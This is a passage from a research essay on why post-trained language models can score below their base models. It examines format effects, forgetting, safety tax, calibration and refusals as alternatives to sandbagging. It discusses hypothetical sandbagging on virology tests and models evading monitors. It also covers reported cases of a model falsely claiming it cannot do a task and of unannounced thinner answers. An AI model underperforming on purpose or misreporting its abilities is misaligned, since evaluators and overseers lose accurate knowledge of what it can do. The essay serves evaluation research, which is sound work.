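So far the format has mostly lowered the post-trained model's score and made the gap too large. It can also lower the base model's score and hide a gap that should be there.

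A base model predicts how a document is likely to continue, and the most likely continuation may be false. If a question reads like the start of a forum thread in which people repeat a popular myth, the myth is a good prediction of what comes next. The TruthfulQA test measures models' tendency to repeat such human falsehoods. A model post-trained to give accurate answers can outscore its base on these questions even if post-training added no knowledge.

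Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 models on ten question sets, including TruthfulQA, in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They turned each answer option into a statement, such as "Earth's core is primarily composed of iron", and checked whether the model gave the correct statement the highest probability. They also asked the questions in the ordinary way. Post-training made little difference to how models ranked the statements but greatly improved their answers to the questions. Bondielli and colleagues infer that post-training mainly teaches a model to turn what it finds probable into an answer. If so, a base model's answers will often understate what it has learned. The study left out reasoning models, so the pattern may differ in the newest systems.

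Better prompting can recover some of the difference. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) got base models to reply like assistants without further training, using only opening instructions and three fixed examples. Llama2-70b did fairly well with just one example. A base model given only a bare question therefore has little opportunity to show what it can do.

According to *daVinci-LLM* (2026), two base models with similar knowledge can score similarly under probability scoring but very differently when they have to write answers, because one saw more questions and answers in pre-training. As developers add more of this material, base scores will rise partly because the models have become better at taking tests.

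The problem is worst on long tasks that require a model to use tools. In October 2025, *APTBench* still described running base models on such tasks from start to finish as infeasible, and turned the tasks into static questions instead. A year later, Qin and colleagues managed it by giving the base models some help. They began each task with three steps from a post-trained model's attempt, after checking that these didn't give away the solution. They also gave the base model one hint if it repeated itself or tried to submit before changing any code.

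The text layout still made a large difference. On a sample of 100 software bugs, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 4.3% when it had to write every step in JSON. It fixed 33.0% in a looser layout that resembled the technical logs common in pre-training data. An evaluator who tried only JSON would have concluded that the base model could hardly do the task.

Even in the better layout, the base models were well behind their post-trained versions on the full set of bugs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 34.2% before post-training and 49.4% after it, and MiMo-V2.5 went from 37.7% to 74.0%. Part of the difference came from base models failing to finish. MiMo's base version ended with no change to the code in 34.7% of its runs, compared with 1.6% for the post-trained version. Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the base and post-trained models used different software.

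If the post-trained MiMo-V2.5 had been sandbagging and had fixed only 45% of the bugs, it would have hidden 29 points of ability and still beaten its base by 7. A search for cases where the base model scores higher would have missed it. A high base score, fairly obtained, is good evidence that the model had an ability before post-training, but a low score is poor evidence that it lacked the ability. On long tasks, nearly all base scores are low.

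### Controls for format

One sensible control is to test each model in several reasonable formats and keep its best score. Gu and colleagues do this for base models by running both lettered and cloze versions, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the same rule. *Gaperon* does it for instruction-tuned models, with and without the chat template. On GSM8K, the Qwen3-14B base model did best without examples, at 97.7%, and the post-trained model did best with eight, at 97.4%. Comparing best scores therefore gives a gap of 0.3 points, down from 30.7 when both models are tested without examples.

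Adding examples to a poor format is not a substitute for using a suitable one. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found that even with up to ten examples in a poor format, models often scored noticeably lower than in the format that suited the task. The evaluator should also give both models the same number of formats and attempts, because scores vary by chance and the best of ten tends to be higher than the best of two.

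A second comparison should use the same format for both models. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) tested base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the same plain prompt, then repeated the test with the chat template. The instruction-tuned model scored higher at every size in both tests, though the template greatly increased some of the margins. *LLM DNA* (2025), which tries to trace which models descend from others, found that omitting the template for every model gave a fairer comparison.

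A plain prompt changes the format, but it also takes the post-trained model out of its usual role as an assistant. A model that sandbags only in that role might score well on a plain prompt, but so might a model that wasn't sandbagging and had scored poorly because of the template. A recovered score would therefore show that the model has the ability, but not why it scored lower before.

Evaluators should therefore report the gap in every fair format they try, since no single format is known to be the right one. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian base models with two defensible set-ups, both using five examples and several prompts, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other. A reader who sees only one gap can't tell whether another reasonable set-up would have removed it. For Llama3-70B on GSM8K, evaluators would report a range of 3.9 to 32.7 points, and only about 4 points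 would need an explanation other than the prompt, such as lost ability, refusals or sandbagging.

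## How far can ordinary post-training lower a score?

Even in a fair format, a post-trained model can score below its base because training it to do one thing changes how it does others. Researchers call this loss of ability the alignment tax. When the loss comes from safety training, they often call it the safety tax, which *SAVeR²* (2026) defines as the fall in a reasoning model's performance between the start and the end of that training, or zero if performance doesn't fall.

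Some of this loss is real damage, which counts toward *B* − *A* in the earlier equation. But post-training can also leave an ability in place and make the model less likely to use it. That loss counts toward *A* − *P*, as does sandbagging. Showing that a post-trained model still has an ability therefore doesn't rule out an ordinary side effect of training as the cause of the lower score.

### Overwritten skills

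A model's skills share many weights. Preference training changes those weights to earn higher ratings, and the ratings cover only the answers the model gives during training. If a change makes answers friendlier but translation slightly worse, nothing restores the translation skill. Over thousands of small changes, the model can lose a skill that nobody meant to remove. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

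OpenAI had this problem with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained to follow instructions using human ratings. Some of the trained models scored lower than GPT-3 on standard language tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a variant, PPO-ptx, that continued training on pre-training text during reinforcement learning and recovered some of the lost performance. People preferred the answers of a PPO-ptx model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Since a much weaker model could still get high ratings, the ratings gave little warning of forgetting.

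In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked how a model's abilities changed during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training. They first taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions. Then they repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one that an automated rater scored highest, and trained the model on those. As the ratings rose, translation from French and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined too. These changes are relative to the instruction-following version, so they don't include anything the model lost while learning to follow instructions.

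Lin and colleagues also tried mixing pre-training text into RLHF to reduce forgetting. Even with up to four times as much of this text as preference data, the method worked less well on two of three tests than averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF, probably because the text covered only about 0.01% of the pre-training data. Developers can't include everything, and few would choose to include weapons-related virology. Forgetting is therefore a plausible explanation for low scores on exactly the tests where sandbagging would be most worrying.

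The best-known comparison on a large model found much less damage. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%, which OpenAI took to suggest that post-training had not substantially changed GPT-4's capability. OpenAI left out free-response questions because its method of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

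Scores on some individual exams changed more than the average did, in both directions. The post-trained model fell from 90.9% to 84.1% on SAT writing and from 72.5% to 66.2% on art history, but rose from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper. These exams are short, so a gap of nearly 7 points may be only three questions: the SAT writing scores match 40 and 37 correct answers out of 44. An evaluator who runs dozens of tests of this length should expect a few such gaps by chance.

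### Reasoning lost to safety training

Much larger losses can follow from a small amount of safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct to reason at length. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. In one version, every response contained brief, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, the responses came from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning about safety.

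| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B, then brief refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B, then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

All figures are percentages. AIME24 and MATH500 contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Training on the brief refusals took about ten minutes on eight processors and lowered the model's average score by 31 points, although none of the test questions warranted a refusal.

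It seems unlikely that the model lost so much mathematical ability in ten minutes of training. It had just been trained on thousands of repetitions of "think briefly, then stop", and it may have done the same on problems that need long reasoning. If so, much of the ability was still there, but the scores alone can't show whether this is what happened.

The size of the loss also varied with the model. On GPQA, training on brief refusals lowered a DeepSeek reasoning model's score by 15.2 points, while training on SafeChain lowered it by only 1.0. Huang and colleagues suspect that SafeChain did little harm because its responses came from a closely related DeepSeek model, so they resembled what the model being trained would have written. A third model, LIMO, lost 8.1 points after training on SafeChain and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

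The table also shows a weakness in comparing only the first and last versions of a model. After SafeChain, s1.1-32B still beat Qwen-32B-instruct by 15.5 points, so an evaluator with only those two scores would see no gap and miss a 7-point loss. After the brief refusals, the same evaluator would see a gap of 8 points, although safety training had removed 31. Reasoning training had added 23 points in between. (Qwen-32B-instruct is itself a post-trained model, so none of these figures is a gap from a raw base.)

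Real developers have good reason to avoid anything as crude as the brief refusals. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce that improvement. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several remedies, one of which freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a study in which safety examples with *shorter* reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning, so length probably doesn't fully explain the damage in Huang's experiment. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier remedies reduced the safety tax but did not quite eliminate it.

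### Overconfidence and sameness

Post-training can also change how a model spreads its probability over possible answers. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. Expected calibration error measures how far confidence and accuracy differ. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group. A model that answered every question with 90% confidence and got 40% right would have an error of 0.5.

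*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Accuracy rose or fell by no more than 3 points. Gemma-3-12B fell from 42.4% to 39.8%, while Gemma-3-4B rose from 27.9% to 29.8%. Calibration got far worse in all seven models, with calibration error rising from between 0.02 and 0.07 in the base versions to between 0.33 and 0.66 after post-training. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, with no comparable gain in accuracy.

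Overconfidence need not change a score if the evaluator only looks at the most probable answer. It matters when the evaluator samples several written answers. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 55% of the time. Post-training sharpens this preference, and the model now gives the wrong answer 95% of the time. Both versions favour the same wrong answer, but in ten attempts the base model has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once, while the post-trained model has a 40% chance. If the base model had slightly favoured the right answer instead, the same sharpening would help, because the post-trained model would be right on nearly every attempt.

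Some tasks need variety even in a single attempt. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama-3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its choices were much more even. Post-training seems to have exaggerated a bias the base model already had.

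The same habit lowered scores in games. In hide-and-seek, a model picked one of several hiding places each round, and a program that could see the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would escape about 85% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 75.5% of the time, and Meta's post-trained version escaped 31.0% of the time, a drop of 44.5 points. The version with only supervised fine-tuning escaped 53.1% of the time, more than the other post-trained models. In rock-paper-scissors, every post-trained model again lost more heavily than the base model of its size.

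West and Potts also ran small poetry contests with human judges. The base model won all four contests on originality and none on pleasantness. The judges' overall preferences matched pleasantness more closely than originality, which may be why preference training favours pleasant poems. Each model wrote only five poems on each of four subjects, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Sandbagging is an implausible explanation for a low score on hide-and-seek. Yet this gap is larger than the 17 points in the imaginary virology test, and it comes from publicly available models and widely used training methods.

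### One attempt or a hundred

Evaluators often report pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

for that problem, and the test score is the average over all problems. With *k* = 1, this is ordinary accuracy.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy while reducing the number of problems it ever solves. Suppose a test has 100 problems, of which 40 are easy, 50 are hard and 10 are too hard for the model both before and after training. The base model solves each easy problem 60% of the time and each hard one 4% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the model happens to find and repeat good approaches to 20 of the hard problems. It now solves those 20 problems 30% of the time and the easy ones 95% of the time, but it never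 solves the other 30 hard problems because it has stopped trying the unusual approaches that occasionally worked on them.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Post-trained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 44% | −18 |
| 10 | 57% | 59% | −3 |
| 100 | 89% | 60% | 29 |

The gaps are calculated from the unrounded scores. The post-trained model does much better with one attempt, but with a hundred, the base model solves nearly all the hard problems while the post-trained model stays at 60. It falls behind here only because training rewarded what worked most often. An evaluator looking at the second result might still find it suspicious that a model so good at easy problems never solves 30 problems that its base could.

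*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, giving both the same prompt without worked examples. The trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as *k* grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128. Tests of coding and visual reasoning gave similar results, though most of them used starting models that already had some post-training.

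With enough attempts, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. The base model solved 25 of these problems and used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of the 25 it solved. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of either model's success, at least on that test.

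Loss of variety apparently explains only part of the pattern. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling as varied as the base model's, its pass@*k* improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them itself. They concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked reasoning, seemed to add new abilities, since the distilled model they tested beat its base at every *k*.

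That conclusion is disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on a planned sequence of tasks (a curriculum) can take a model beyond its base. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would do so. They found that increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped a little. Their models had at most 32 billion weights, and developers have since trained far larger ones, so the crossover may come later in current systems or not at all.

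Evaluators therefore need to know the number of attempts to interpret a gap. A gap at *k* = 100 but not at *k* = 1 fits narrowing well. Sandbagging would more naturally lower both scores, although a model could in principle hold back only on hard problems. Narrowing may also have added to some of the gaps in the January 2026 comparison by Munjal and colleagues, which allowed 20 attempts per problem.

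### How unusual is a large fall?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post, argues that post-training has made virtually all leading models more capable, citing GPT-4 and its base model as an example. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic study in which alignment training improved large models but made those with fewer than about 10 billion weights perform worse. If that is right, a large modern model scoring well below its base would be unusual enough to need an explanation.

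Post-training can raise some scores substantially. Gemma-3-12B rose from 16.3% to 55.8% on the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set, and from 19.4% to 77.1% on a test of following instructions. But post-training can make a model more useful without raising every score, and GPT-4 gained only 0.3 points on the multiple-choice exams. Hu and colleagues' MMLU-Pro results are also evidence against the 10-billion rule, since the two smallest Gemma models improved and the two largest got worse.

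A reader of the post objected that it credits alignment with gains from helpfulness training. If raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness, the reader expected capability to stay the same or improve. This fits Huang's results, where reasoning training raised the scores and safety training lowered them. A post-trained model can score higher than its base overall even if some of its training lowered its score considerably.

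Whether a benign loss is plausible therefore depends on the task.

| Task | Model | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | Gemma-3-12B | 56.2 | 56.4 | −0.2 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 | 58.4 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 29.1 | 2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 2.6 |
| SAT writing | GPT-4 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 6.8 |
| GPQA, after brief refusals | s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 23.2 |
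| Hide-and-seek | Llama-3.1-70B | 75.5 | 31.0 | 44.5 |

"Before" is the base model in every row except the one for s1.1-32B, where it is the reasoning model before safety training.

The WMDP rows are the most relevant because WMDP is close to the virology test in the running example. It is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Hu and colleagues ran it on only two pairs of models, neither near the frontier, and found almost no benign loss. Still, a 17-point gap on questions like these would be about seven times the 2.4 points that Qwen2.5-7B lost. GPT-4 lost more than 2.4 points on several of its exams, but those exams were so short that a few questions could account for the difference.

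Other dangerous-capability tests are more like the bottom rows of the table. Planning a long laboratory procedure depends on extended reasoning, which badly designed safety training can damage. Tests of finding software vulnerabilities may allow many attempts, since an attacker needs only one success, so narrowing could lower their scores. Unpredictability may help in sabotage tests if the model has to evade a monitor. West and Potts suggest that losing this skill could be good for safety, because unpredictable strategies are useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings. A 17-point gap would be less surprising on any of these tests.

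### What averaging the weights can show

Lin and colleagues' most successful remedy for forgetting was to average each weight's values from before and after RLHF. The averaged model recovered some of the lost skills while keeping most of the improvement in its ratings. Hu and colleagues similarly combined the weights of base and post-trained models, using a setting λ that runs from 0 (all base) to 1 (all post-trained).

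This looks like a promising way to investigate a gap. If post-training had thoroughly erased an ability, moving a short way back towards the base shouldn't restore much of it. Gemma-3-12B had a gap of 2.5 points on MMLU-Pro. At λ = 0.8, with only a fifth of the weight on the base, the averaged model recovered about nine-tenths of that gap, so most of the lost ability had evidently survived post-training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect this. It reports that aligned models tend to revert towards their pre-training behaviour when trained further, and that larger models do so more strongly.

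The evidence is weaker at λ = 0.5, because the base model then contributes as much as the post-trained one and may be supplying the ability. Averaging can also raise a score when the two models perform about equally. Gemma-3-12B scored 56.2% on WMDP before post-training and 56.4% after, but an equal mix of the two reached 58.8%. An evaluator who saw only the 56.4% and the 58.8% might conclude that the post-trained model had been hiding hazardous knowledge, even though the base model scored no higher than the post-trained one.

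We also can't tell from a recovered score why the ability was suppressed, because averaging weakens everything that post-training changed. It would partly undo forgetting, overconfidence or learned refusals, and it would probably weaken trained sandbagging too. In Hu and colleagues' tests, moving Gemma-3-12B just a tenth of the way back to its base cut its score on a toxicity test, where higher is safer, from 86.4 to 58.2. An averaged model that does better at virology may have stopped sandbagging, or it may only have lost some of its safety training.

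## How much of a gap comes from refusals?

Most tests give no marks for a refused question, so a model can score badly on a subject it knows well. In the virology example, the base model scored 62% and the post-trained model 45%. Suppose post-training removed no knowledge, but the model now refuses 27 of every 100 questions, whether or not it knows the answers. It would get 62% of the other 73 right and score 45%, so refusals would explain the whole gap.

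Refusals should lower scores mainly on weapons, hacking and the other dangerous subjects that safety training targets. A model that sandbagged to avoid restrictions would lower its scores on the same subjects. Either sandbagging or ordinary safety training could therefore explain why a model does well on everything except dangerous tests.

Refusals can reduce a model's score to zero. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges in which the model has to find a hidden string. The researchers gave each model every challenge three times and counted refusals as failures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 times and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 times and scored 9.4%. On a test of defensive security work, where the two models rarely or never refused, Fable scored 88.4% and Sol scored 91.4%. The researchers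 attribute Fable's zero to policy filters and don't treat it as evidence that the model can't hack.

### Open refusals and thinner answers

An open refusal is easy to recognise because the model explicitly declines to help. A soft refusal, in which the model gives only part of an answer, is harder to spot. The model may disclose the omission, for instance by explaining how a virus spreads and saying that it will leave out laboratory methods. Or it may give three of the six relevant points without indicating that it has left any out.

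Automated graders can miss refusals that the model doesn't announce. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) uses an AI judge to label each reply as refused or not refused, and partial compliance counts as not refused if it includes harmful details. Those labels may be enough to measure whether a model complies. But if an evaluator used them to explain a low score, marks lost to a less complete answer would look like missing knowledge. Anthropic's transcript review of Claude Opus 4.6 partly avoided this problem by also grading for unhelpfulness.

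A model can also refuse by claiming that it can't do the task. *Won't vs. Can't*, a post by Anthropic researchers, reports that Claude 3 Sonnet can draw pictures out of text characters but often claimed it couldn't when the subject seemed harmful. An evaluator who believed this claim would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill.

### Base models refuse too

Base models can refuse requests even though they have had no safety training, so their scores may also include refusals. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

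A refusal is a likely continuation of text that looks like a harmful request to an assistant. Qwen and Gemma may also have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals, which had spread online by the time their developers trained them. But LLaMA 1 refused about half the harmful requests even though its web data predates ChatGPT, so copied ChatGPT replies can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers then looked in the models for a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding it to the base models' activity made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, even when the direction came from the chat version. In these two families, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already in the base models.

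In LLaMA 1, by contrast, removing the direction barely changed how often the base model refused, and its refusals were short and blunt. When the base model's own direction was added, it often claimed not to understand a request or to be unable to carry it out. These replies are particularly hard for an evaluator to interpret, because a base model may also say "I don't know how to" when it really doesn't know.

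These refusals can make the base score far too low. Suppose both models know the answers to 62% of a set of openly harmful virology questions, and they refuse at the average rates from the experiment whether or not they know the answer. The base model would score 32% and the post-trained model 6%. The scores would differ by 26 points even though the models know the same amount, and the base score would be 30 points too low.

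The problem is probably smaller on an exam with solved examples, which doesn't look like a conversation with an assistant. In a follow-up test, the base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of the harmful requests after a plain prompt and all of them after an introduction describing a helpful, polite assistant. Evaluators should therefore count refusals by both models, and avoid describing the base model as an assistant in the prompt if they want to measure its knowledge.

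### Leaving out refusals or asking again

The simplest way to correct for refusals is to score only the questions a model answers. In the opening example, the post-trained model answered 73 questions and got 45 right, or 62%, the same as its base model. The correction works there only because the model's refusals were unrelated to whether it could have answered correctly.

Real refusals may not be so convenient. The table shows the result of applying this remedy to three versions of GPT-5.6 on Cybench, using the counts that Kassianik and colleagues report. It also shows the models' results in later runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account.

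| Model | Refused runs | Score with refusals as failures | Score without refused runs | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Terra | 39 of 117 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Luna | 10 of 117 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 72.6% |

Leaving out refusals gives Sol a perfect score, but on only 11 runs. The score is partly a result of how refusals were counted, since only failed runs could count as refusals. The software also searched for phrases expressing inability, so a run in which the model tried hard and then said it couldn't do the task could have counted as a refusal. Both rules would make the remaining runs look better than the model's usual work.

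The later scores are 12 to 15 points lower than the scores without refusals, but this drop is not a reliable measure of the selection bias. All three models also lost 12 to 15 points on the defensive test, where none of them had refused anything in the earlier runs, so something other than access must have changed. Kassianik and colleagues warn that the two sets of runs are not a controlled comparison. The later runs do show that Sol's 9.4% was far below its ability.

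An evaluator who doesn't know why a model refused can report a range of possible scores. In the virology example, the post-trained model got 45 questions right and declined 27. Its true score is between 45%, if it could have answered none of the declined questions correctly, and 72%, if it could have answered all of them correctly. The base model's 62% falls inside that range, so the scores don't show whether post-training removed any knowledge. Scoring both models only on the questions the post-trained model answered would make the comparison fairer, but it would leave out the questions that model classed as most dangerous.

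Another option is to ask again until the model complies. If a model answers a question 10% of the time, it has an 88% chance of answering at least once in 20 attempts. The evaluator should grade the first real answer, right or wrong, because continuing until the model gets the question right would inflate the score. Asking again can't help with questions that the model refuses every time.

Getting past a refusal with a clever prompt or with examples may also produce answers that are worse than the model's best. An evaluator who has worked on unpublished weapons tests reports that these methods usually draw out weaker answers than fine-tuning does, especially on extreme subjects such as plans for mass killing. This is one person's experience, reported without data. If it is right, an evaluator could record no refusals and still underestimate the model's ability.

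### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model offers a more direct comparison, because it should answer the dangerous questions that the released model declines. If its score is *H*, the gap splits into two parts:

*B* − *P* = (*B* − *H*) + (*H* − *P*).

If the helpful-only model scored 60% on the virology test, refusals would account for 15 of the 17 points, and the other 2 would need another explanation. This assumes that the helpful-only model and the released one differ only in their willingness to answer. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without refusals. They then have to train a helpful-only model separately, and that training may change more than the refusals.

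In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, fine-tuned Llama models to answer harmful requests instead of refusing, using only 55 such requests with detailed answers. They then tested the models on the chemistry part of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, using its usual multiple-choice questions and 39 open-ended versions chosen for being clearly unsafe. The table shows percentages before and after the fine-tuning.

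| Model | Multiple choice, correct | Open-ended, refused | Open-ended, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54 → 52 | 80 → 8 | 18 → 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 → 64 | 46 → 8 | 15 → 15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66 → 66 | 64 → 21 | 15 → 23 |

The multiple-choice scores hardly changed, so refusals can't have lowered these models' scores much on that version of the test. If one of them had scored 17 points below its base on it, refusals would have been a poor explanation. The same gap on the open-ended questions would have been unsurprising, since the original models refused about half of them or more.

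In the last column, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell by 72 points, but it gave no more correct answers. It may not have known the answers without options to choose from. The grader is also unreliable. It classed 84% of one smaller model's replies as refusals and 18% as correct, which adds up to more than 100%. Bowen and colleagues have more confidence in the multiple-choice results. With only 39 questions and a grader like this, an evaluator couldn't calculate *H* − *P* precisely.

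### Scores before and after safety measures

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should publish dangerous-capability results from both before and after they apply safety measures. The earlier results estimate what an attacker could do by stealing the model or getting past its safeguards, and the later results show whether the safeguards work on the released version. A model that refuses every dangerous request might still be unsafe to release as a downloadable file, because users can remove refusals with a little fine-tuning. If a model doesn't know anything dangerous, it might be harmless even without refusals.

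They illustrated this with four models available at the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the open-ended dangerous questions, and o1 with no more than 15%. On a test of knowledge alone, the two would have looked about equally dangerous.

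A review of companies' reports found that few gave both results. OpenAI had given both for o1. Anthropic had reported on "low-refusal" versions of its models without saying how often these still refused, and Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place. Reporting has since improved in places. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own, and that the fully trained model still refused to run one.

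One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if the helpful-only model can't do anything dangerous, it hardly matters whether the released one refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still shows whether the safeguards would hold for a more capable successor. They also acknowledge that their proposal addresses misuse by people, and that capability tests may reveal little about a model that deceives its evaluators. Publishing both results would still be very useful for interpreting a gap between base and post-trained scores, because outsiders currently can't calculate *H* − *P* unless the developer gives them *H*.

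### Thinner answers for malicious users

In 2026, researchers used HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, to look for unannounced soft refusals. They rewrote 494 of its prompts in two versions that asked the same medical question, but one implied that the user was malicious. In one pair, a woman says her 76-year-old husband suddenly started slurring his words and drooling while she was sorting receipts. The receipts are pledges for a charity drive in one version and fakes to cover up donations she has pocketed in the other.

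The researchers excluded any question where a model refused, announced a partial answer or gave at least as much attention to ethics as to medicine. If this happened with one version, they dropped both, so each model's two scores covered the same questions. They ran everything four times and averaged the results.

Models scored lower when the user seemed malicious. Their answers were shorter and made fewer points, and HealthBench awards marks for each relevant point. But the advice they gave was no less accurate. An AI model picked out statements that contradicted the answers given to other users, and another check found that neither side was consistently right more often. Excluding every answer that mentioned ethics made little difference to the results.

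A second experiment asked models to review the scientific literature on various topics from memory. They tended to cite fewer papers and make fewer factual claims for malicious users, though less consistently. They were no more likely to invent papers or misreport findings.

The effect was almost absent on multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological and other weapons. The researchers made the user sound like a terrorist or criminal and resampled until the model complied. Accuracy fell in only two models, both from the Llama 3.1 family, because they formatted more of their answers incorrectly. Their correctly formatted answers were just as accurate. There was no effect in a small experiment where models wrote code to train other models.

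This evidence makes unannounced soft refusals a plausible cause of a small gap on tests that reward long, detailed answers, but not of a large gap on a multiple-choice test. The effects on HealthBench were small and sometimes inconsistent, and the test is known to favour longer answers. The malicious wording might also have suggested that the user wanted less detail, although the researchers tried to prevent this.

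Helpful-only models also gave less complete answers to malicious users. These were publicly available models that others had modified to remove refusals, and a few refusals remained. The modification may have removed most refusals without removing the tendency to give less help, or the incomplete answers may be unrelated to safety training. In either case, an evaluator can't assume that a helpful-only model gives its fullest answer, so *H* − *P* may understate how much the released model is withholding.

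### Limits imposed by the provider

An answer can also be worse than the model's best because the company has interfered with it. The system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, described a classifier that detected requests about developing frontier language models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* explains that Anthropic would then quietly weaken the model's answers, for example by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. After public criticism, Anthropic switched to visibly passing such requests to an older model. It said "We made the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

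An outside evaluator measuring Fable's skill at AI research through the public service could have recorded a low score without seeing any refusal. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that the boundary between frontier development and other AI research is blurry, so the classifier could have affected work it wasn't meant for. The base model would have run without this classifier. Evaluators need to test the weights without the provider's filters before attributing a gap to something the model learned.

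### Is an unannounced soft refusal sandbagging?

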